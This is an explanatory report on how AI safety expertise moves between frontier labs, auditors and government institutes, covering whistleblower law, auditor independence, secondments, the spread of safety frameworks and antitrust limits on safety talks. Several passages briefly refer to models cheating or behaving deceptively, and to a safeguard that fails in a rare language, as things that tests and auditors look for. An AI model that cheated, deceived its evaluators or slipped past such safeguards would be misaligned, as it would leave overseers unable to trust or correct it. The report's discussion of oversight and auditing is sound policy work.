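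Federal whistleblower protection in the United States is patchy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's listing therefore extended this protection to staff who report suspicions that the company has misled investors about safety, while OpenAI is still private. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety, and would stop companies from making them sign away those rights.

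None of these laws can make a rival lab hire someone who has reported her last employer. They are most useful to people who want to stay in their jobs and have evidence of a particular violation.

### Pay and staffing at government institutes

A government institute can act on a whistleblower's report only if its staff can understand it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compete with the labs to hire people who can.

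| Employer | Typical pay for technical staff | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about £65,000 to £145,000 ($85,000 to $190,000) | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | up to about $195,000 | None |
| Anthropic, staff software engineer | $350,000 to $850,000 base salary | Often worth more than the salary |

The British institute has recruited better than these figures might suggest. It pays technical specialists an allowance on top of their civil-service salary, and it hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. It had more technical safety researchers than any leading lab, by the narrow count described earlier. It can also offer researchers access to unreleased models from several companies, which no single lab can.

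The American centre started much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, less than the $25 million of unvested stock that Ines would give up by leaving her lab. The centre also recruits mainly citizens, which excludes many of the field's best researchers.

Higher salaries would help governments most in recruiting people early in their careers, who have little stock to lose. Raising a junior researcher's pay from $150,000 to $250,000 might be enough to compete with a charity or a university. To recruit senior researchers, governments have to rely on the appeal of the work or reduce what those researchers lose by moving.

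### Who can audit six companies

The shortage of independent experts has become more urgent because SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the hiring commitment by signing a contract on 31 December.

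If each audit needed ten technical specialists, six audits would need 60. That is about 18% of the roughly 340 technical safety researchers who worked at non-profits and start-ups in 2025, and most of those researchers already have other work.

The specialist non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, know the models best but are small. Brundage's new institute, AVERI, promotes auditing, but he says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". Some of the specialists also have close ties to the labs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, whose staff took part in the investigation, replied that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined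 the board after the investigation ended. Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR raises a similar issue, although his experience also makes him useful there.

Large consultancies and accounting firms have enough staff but less knowledge of frontier models, and many do business with the labs. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs, should control what they publish, and should have the same access as the labs' own senior risk staff. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell ChatGPT to companies, which would probably rule it out as an auditor of OpenAI under the first condition.

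Cybersecurity assessment companies are another possibility. Avani Desai, who runs one of them, Schellman, warns that the White House agreement has a "giant loophole" because nobody has settled who will check the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. She still has a point, because a lab that can pick any auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

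The most practical arrangement for the first audits is probably for a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole job and hire specialists for particular parts, such as biological weapons or deceptive behaviour in models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes this for organisations that don't have all the skills they need. Security procedures and board records could come first, since many firms can already examine those. Judging a lab's training methods would take longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests training academics as auditors, since they have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. This would be harder if professors continued to leave for the labs.

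### Moving expertise to the overseers

Secondments, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation, are the quickest way to share expertise. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company this way. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors above all need access to people, which they get by working in the building. He also worries that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff every Friday will find it hard to criticise them. Rotating evaluators every six months would reduce that risk, though each new group would need time to learn the company's systems.

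Control over publication matters as much as access. Under the plan, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' findings, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo objects to any such power, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the plan will produce meaningful oversight. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. An independent arbitrator could decide disputed cases so that the company does not judge its own claims.

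Secondments from a lab to a government institute are riskier because the researcher would still depend on the lab for her pay, stock and the job she planned to return to. She could safely teach officials how a training run works, but she should not help to judge her own employer or its rivals. Borrowing staff from universities and non-profits avoids most of this conflict of interest, and a US programme already allows it.

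Rules on stock ownership raise a related problem, because so many experts own stock in the labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. This is a sensible compromise for a small field, but it doesn't cover stock in competitors. A former Anthropic researcher who still owned Anthropic shares could lead an audit of OpenAI and profit from a damaging report. Lead auditors should therefore own no stock in any frontier lab.

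Selling shares can be difficult, however. Former OpenAI staff generally have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, which gives the company some control over who can become an auditor. An independent trustee could hold the shares in the meantime and give any gain after the auditor's appointment to charity, so the auditor would have no financial reason to care about the share price.

A waiting period between working at a lab and auditing it reduces the influence of old friendships. Like garden leave, it also makes a person's knowledge less current, especially if she specialises in one system. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties, which keeps most of their knowledge available.

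Waiting periods for evaluators who want to join a lab would stop them from softening a report in the hope of a job. But a contract clause imposing one would probably be void in California, like other non-competes. American financial law addresses a similar problem by restricting the firm, which leaves the individual free to change jobs. An accounting firm cannot audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI would require a lab to change auditors if it hired a leading member of its current auditor's team.

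Continued vesting would let senior researchers keep the stock they now lose by leaving. Some Wall Street banks already offer it to employees who enter government. If Ines's lab did the same, she could join a public institute without giving up her $25 million in stock. Twenty such moves would cost the labs $500 million in stock they had already promised to staff.

Critics argue that the banks' practice makes officials grateful to the industry they oversee. In its simplest form, it would also leave Ines owning shares in a company she might have to test. The lab could instead convert her stock into a fixed sum on the day she left and pay it regardless of what she later found. It should also have to offer the same terms to anyone who joins an approved public body. Otherwise, it could reserve them for people it expected to be friendly. American law complicates the scheme. It bars officials from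 handling matters in which they have a financial interest, and it restricts outside payments for government work, so the payment would have to be a reward for her past work at the lab.

She would still give up the stock she could have earned by staying, perhaps another $10 million a year. Continued vesting would therefore appeal most to people who already want to move to public service and are waiting for their next shares to vest.

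## How safety practice spreads between companies

If a safety researcher finds a better way to catch a model cheating, the public benefits more when every frontier lab uses the method than when only her employer does. Other labs might learn it from a paper, an industry body or a researcher who changes jobs, or a law might require them to use it. Non-competes, visa rules and unvested stock slow only the spread that happens through job changes, so their effect on safety depends on how much safety practice spreads that way.

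### What spreads and how

| | Publication | People changing jobs | Shared industry bodies | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Spread easily | Adds little | Can agree on a common format | Can require every company to have one |
| Test methods and tools | Spread well unless the details are dangerous or secret | Helps a lab set them up and read the results | Can share details too sensitive to publish | Can require testing, but not good judgment about it |
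| Tacit knowledge | Spreads poorly | The main route | Spreads a little through joint work | Hardly spreads |
| Willingness to act on a bad result | Outsiders can press a company to keep its word | Depends on the new employer's managers | Companies may act if others do too | Can punish a company that does nothing |

A lab can publish the software for a safety test, but someone who has run the test many times also knows what a normal score looks like and which alarming results usually turn out to be bugs. Another lab that wants this tacit knowledge quickly has to hire that person or work alongside them.

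Some tests are too dangerous to publish in full. Questions that test whether a model can help make a biological weapon might also help a criminal, and future models might learn the answers from them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new abilities. The arrangement is voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members share.

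Labs can also test each other's models, which an article in Lawfare recommends as "cross red-teaming". In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each company learned something about the other's methods without anyone changing jobs.

Willingness to act is the hardest part of safety practice to spread between companies. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each lab might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to do so alone. A cautious researcher who joins a rival does not solve this problem, because she rarely has the authority to delay a release there.

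### What inventors take to a new employer

Economists have mostly used patents to study the knowledge that workers carry between jobs. A patent cites earlier inventions, so its citations give a rough record of whose ideas the inventor used. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced citations to important semiconductor patents and followed the engineers who held major patents from firm to firm. Knowledge tended to stay local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and more of it flowed locally in regions where engineers moved more between local firms. Because the study compares regions, something else about Silicon Valley could have caused both the mobility and the local knowledge flows.

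Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, followed individual inventions instead. They took 3,976 American patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed firms, and matched each with a patent of the same age and technical field whose inventor stayed. They counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move. The matched patents show how much the firm's interest in the field would have grown without the hire.

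Singh and Agrawal found that hiring an inventor roughly tripled a firm's use of her earlier ideas. A firm that hired someone with 100 patents would cite those patents about 4 times a year, up from about 1.4. But almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own earlier work, and only a third came from inventors who had not collaborated with her. Her share also stayed high for years, although they had expected it to fall as colleagues learned from her. The published version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), puts the total increase at 219%, compared with 202% in the earlier version, and reports that much of the spread to others was limited to her immediate collaborators.

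A lab that hires an expert in detecting deception may benefit more from her own future work than from other staff learning her skills, so it could lose most of the benefit if she leaves. Safety methods may last better than patented ideas, though, because once a lab has built a test into its release procedure, other staff can run it without her. Firms also choose whom to hire, so some of the change that follows a hire may reflect plans they already had.

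Wang, Feng and Sun asked in *AI Spillover is Different* whether companies become more productive when they hire AI workers from employers that have many of them. Their sample included 2,189 listed American companies that hired AI workers from 15,964 employers between 2010 and 2023. For each company, they calculated the average share of AI workers at the employers it recruited from, weighted by the number of recruits. If three-quarters of a company's recruits came from a firm with 4% AI staff and the rest from a firm with 0.8%, the average would be 3.2%.

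Doubling this average was associated with about 0.35% more sales from the same staff, capital and materials. The gain came mainly from recruits whose previous employers had flat hierarchies or regularly built prototypes and ran controlled experiments. Recruits from other employers brought little or no gain. When the researchers included both traits in one calculation, only flat hierarchies still had a clear effect.

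The study's measure of flatness is the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, which is hard to separate from company size. A company with 20,000 staff and ten levels scores 2,000, while a start-up with 40 staff and four levels scores 10. The result may partly mean that people from large companies are more useful recruits. The study also compares different companies in the same industry, so well-run companies may both sell more and recruit from better places. The researchers partly addressed this by using differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, and found effects in the same direction.

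This evidence concerns sales rather than safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies in those years. Still, safety researchers plausibly also differ in what they can pass on. Someone who ran experiments on models during training probably brings more to a new lab than someone who only reviewed the finished models.

### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the easiest to trace, because companies publish them with dates. A company uses its framework to list the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping to make weapons, and the safeguards it will need if a model has those abilities.

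| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrived; Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks |
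| April 2025 | OpenAI published its second version |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind published its third version |
| January 2026 | California began requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it |
| February 2026 | Anthropic published its third version |

People moving between labs explain little of the early spread of safety policies. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI almost three years before Anthropic published its policy, so they did not bring a finished framework with them. OpenAI published its own within three months, and Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, had come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A company could also copy the main idea by reading Anthropic's document.

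However, Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI, helped to create the idea. She led ARC Evals, the non-profit project that became METR, and Anthropic thanked the project for its help with the policy. She brought knowledge of frontier models to an organisation that could advise several companies, which may have done more to spread the practice than joining a rival company would have.

Government pressure best explains why so many companies adopted safety frameworks. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI published its framework the next month. The commitment that companies later signed in Seoul set a deadline for publishing. Several companies published just days before the deadline, and several other signatories missed it. By the end of 2025, a dozen companies had frameworks, including Naver in South Korea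 and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, both far from the San Francisco job market.

Some companies are now legally required to keep that promise. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company decides what the framework requires and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for companies to have a framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

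Competition for staff may have added to the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that he tells people who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This depends on researchers being free to choose among several labs, so restrictions on mobility would weaken the effect even if people who changed jobs carried no knowledge with them.

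Amodei has an obvious interest in this story because it makes Anthropic's success look good for everyone's safety, and he gives no figures. A better test would compare companies that lost many recruits to Anthropic with similar companies that lost few, and see which adopted its practices sooner. No published study has done this for safety frameworks.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it when a competitor is ahead, and companies can copy each other's exceptions as easily as each other's promises. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it could relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would do much less good unless other companies took similar ones. In the third version of its framework, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards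 were not ready, regardless of what its rivals did.

Embedding outside evaluators, a more recent practice, spread within weeks, at least on paper. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to it, and the White House Accord that leading companies signed later that month recommended similar steps. That left little time for anyone to change jobs in between. Lessons evaluators learn inside one lab, such as where to look for problems, will take longer to reach the others.

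### Safety and capability knowledge travel together

Anthropic's founding shows why the benefits of labor mobility are hard to separate from its drawbacks. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early large language models, and Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They also brought experience in safety research and wanted to run a more careful company. Their new company published the first safety framework, but it also became another competitor in the race to build more powerful models. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence on others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

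How much a researcher can teach her new lab about safety or capabilities depends on what her old lab has already published. Suppose a researcher named Ines moves from lab A to lab B, and she knows a test for deceptive behaviour and a method for training stronger models. B would need four months to work out either one alone. If A had already published a paper on one of them, the paper would have saved B three of those months, and Ines would add only the last month's worth, the part that takes experience.

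| What A has already published | Safety work Ines saves B | Capability work she saves B | A's lead after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| The safety test | 1 month | 4 months | 2 months |
| The training method | 4 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Both | 1 month | 1 month | 5 months |

Labs have more reason to publish a safety test than a valuable training method, so the case in the second row is probably the most common. Ines's move would then add little to B's safety but cut A's lead by two-thirds. This doesn't justify keeping the test secret, because the paper gave B most of the test's value without also giving it the training method. But the safety case for moving people between labs weakens as labs publish their safety work more openly.

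The example assumes that a shorter lead is bad for the public. That is true if A would have used its six months to test its model more carefully, and if having B close behind makes both companies rush. If A would have spent the time making its model more powerful, the public loses little when B catches up. B may also be the more careful company. Jan Leike and John Schulman took knowledge of both kinds from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Whether that made the public safer depends partly on which company would handle a dangerous model better.

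The effect of a move also depends on the researcher's specialty. People who test finished models may know little about how their lab trained them, and pretraining engineers may know little about safety. A lab could therefore second a testing specialist to a rival to set up a test, without lending anyone who knows its training methods.

### Who is left out

Most researchers who leave Google DeepMind go to another leading company, so their tacit knowledge stays within a few companies. Suppose 50 safety researchers change jobs in a year, and 45 of them move between five leading labs. Each lab hires nine of them on average. If 50 smaller developers, universities and public institutes share the other five, at least 45 of those organizations get none.

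Almeida and Kogut found that knowledge in the semiconductor industry moves with engineers. If safety knowledge does too, labs around San Francisco will learn from each other faster than a developer in Paris or Seoul can learn from them. Few people are likely to move from an American lab's safety team to a Chinese company. Chinese companies make the best open models, so weak safety practice at one of them could affect users everywhere.

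Published work can reach smaller developers. In May 2024 the British government's AI safety institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, free for anyone to use. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing risks from frontier models. A smaller developer still needs someone who can judge whether its tests are good enough. A public institute could employ such people and lend them to several developers in turn.

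### Publication limits and confidentiality

DeepMind's stricter publication rules of 2025 make it harder for safety practices to spread through published research. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported that researchers found it more difficult to publish work that might expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. Companies have a good commercial reason to withhold valuable techniques, but much safety research is aimed at finding weaknesses in products, and other labs may have the same ones. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and to helping the wider research community.

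Limits on publication also make departing staff more valuable to rivals. If a lab publishes neither its tests nor its training methods, a rival can learn them only by hiring someone from the lab or by repeating the work. A lab that keeps more secrets therefore has more reason to want long non-competes.

Confidentiality agreements restrict what researchers may pass on when they change companies. A researcher can normally use her general skill at a new lab, but not her old employer's unpublished test questions or its records of failed safeguards. It is often unclear whether a piece of knowledge is general skill or confidential information. If she remembers that a safeguard fails when users write in a rare language, she may not know whether she can warn her new colleagues. A cautious lawyer would tell her to say nothing, and the new lab might then repeat the mistake.

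Companies could reduce this problem by listing safety information that former employees may share with other companies, such as ways of attacking a model and signs that a test has gone wrong. The list could exclude anything that would help train a stronger model or build a weapon. Each company would give up a small advantage, so it would be more willing to do this if the others did the same. The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural place to agree on the list.

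### Antitrust and safety talks

Any such agreement between competitors raises questions under the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of an investigation may discourage labs from testing jointly and sharing information even when the public would clearly benefit.

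The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Two labs that share a test for deception can still compete on price, quality and speed. If they agree to delay their next models, customers get less than competition would have given them, which is closer to what the law forbids. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers the possibility that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

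If AI labs agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe, their good intentions might not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a national engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. The labs would have to explain why their case was different.

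In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to his proposals the same day. Altman said in response that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety.

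Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including the remarks about a waiver.

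The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and several chief executives welcoming the same essay does not obviously count as one. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation. If lawyers tell executives that public remarks about slowing down may become evidence, the executives may stop making them, and employees and the public would learn less about what the companies think is safe.

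Opponents of an exemption worry that companies would use it to protect their profits. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Their concern is reasonable, since companies that meet to discuss when a model is safe to release could easily end up discussing when its release would be profitable.

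Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes allow more collective safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave such guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, when they announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement could cover safety tests, incident reports and ways of attacking models.

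Guidance of this kind would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and it would be a poor basis for an agreement to slow down. To slow development, Congress could impose the same duty on every company, so that none needed an agreement with a rival. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would include outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Legislation is slow, however, and Amodei makes the same point about political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

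Until the authorities offer clearer guidance, a lab that wants a competitor's unwritten safety knowledge may find it legally simpler to hire one of the competitor's researchers than to arrange a long series of meetings. But a recruit also brings knowledge of how to build more powerful models, while the meetings could be limited to safety.
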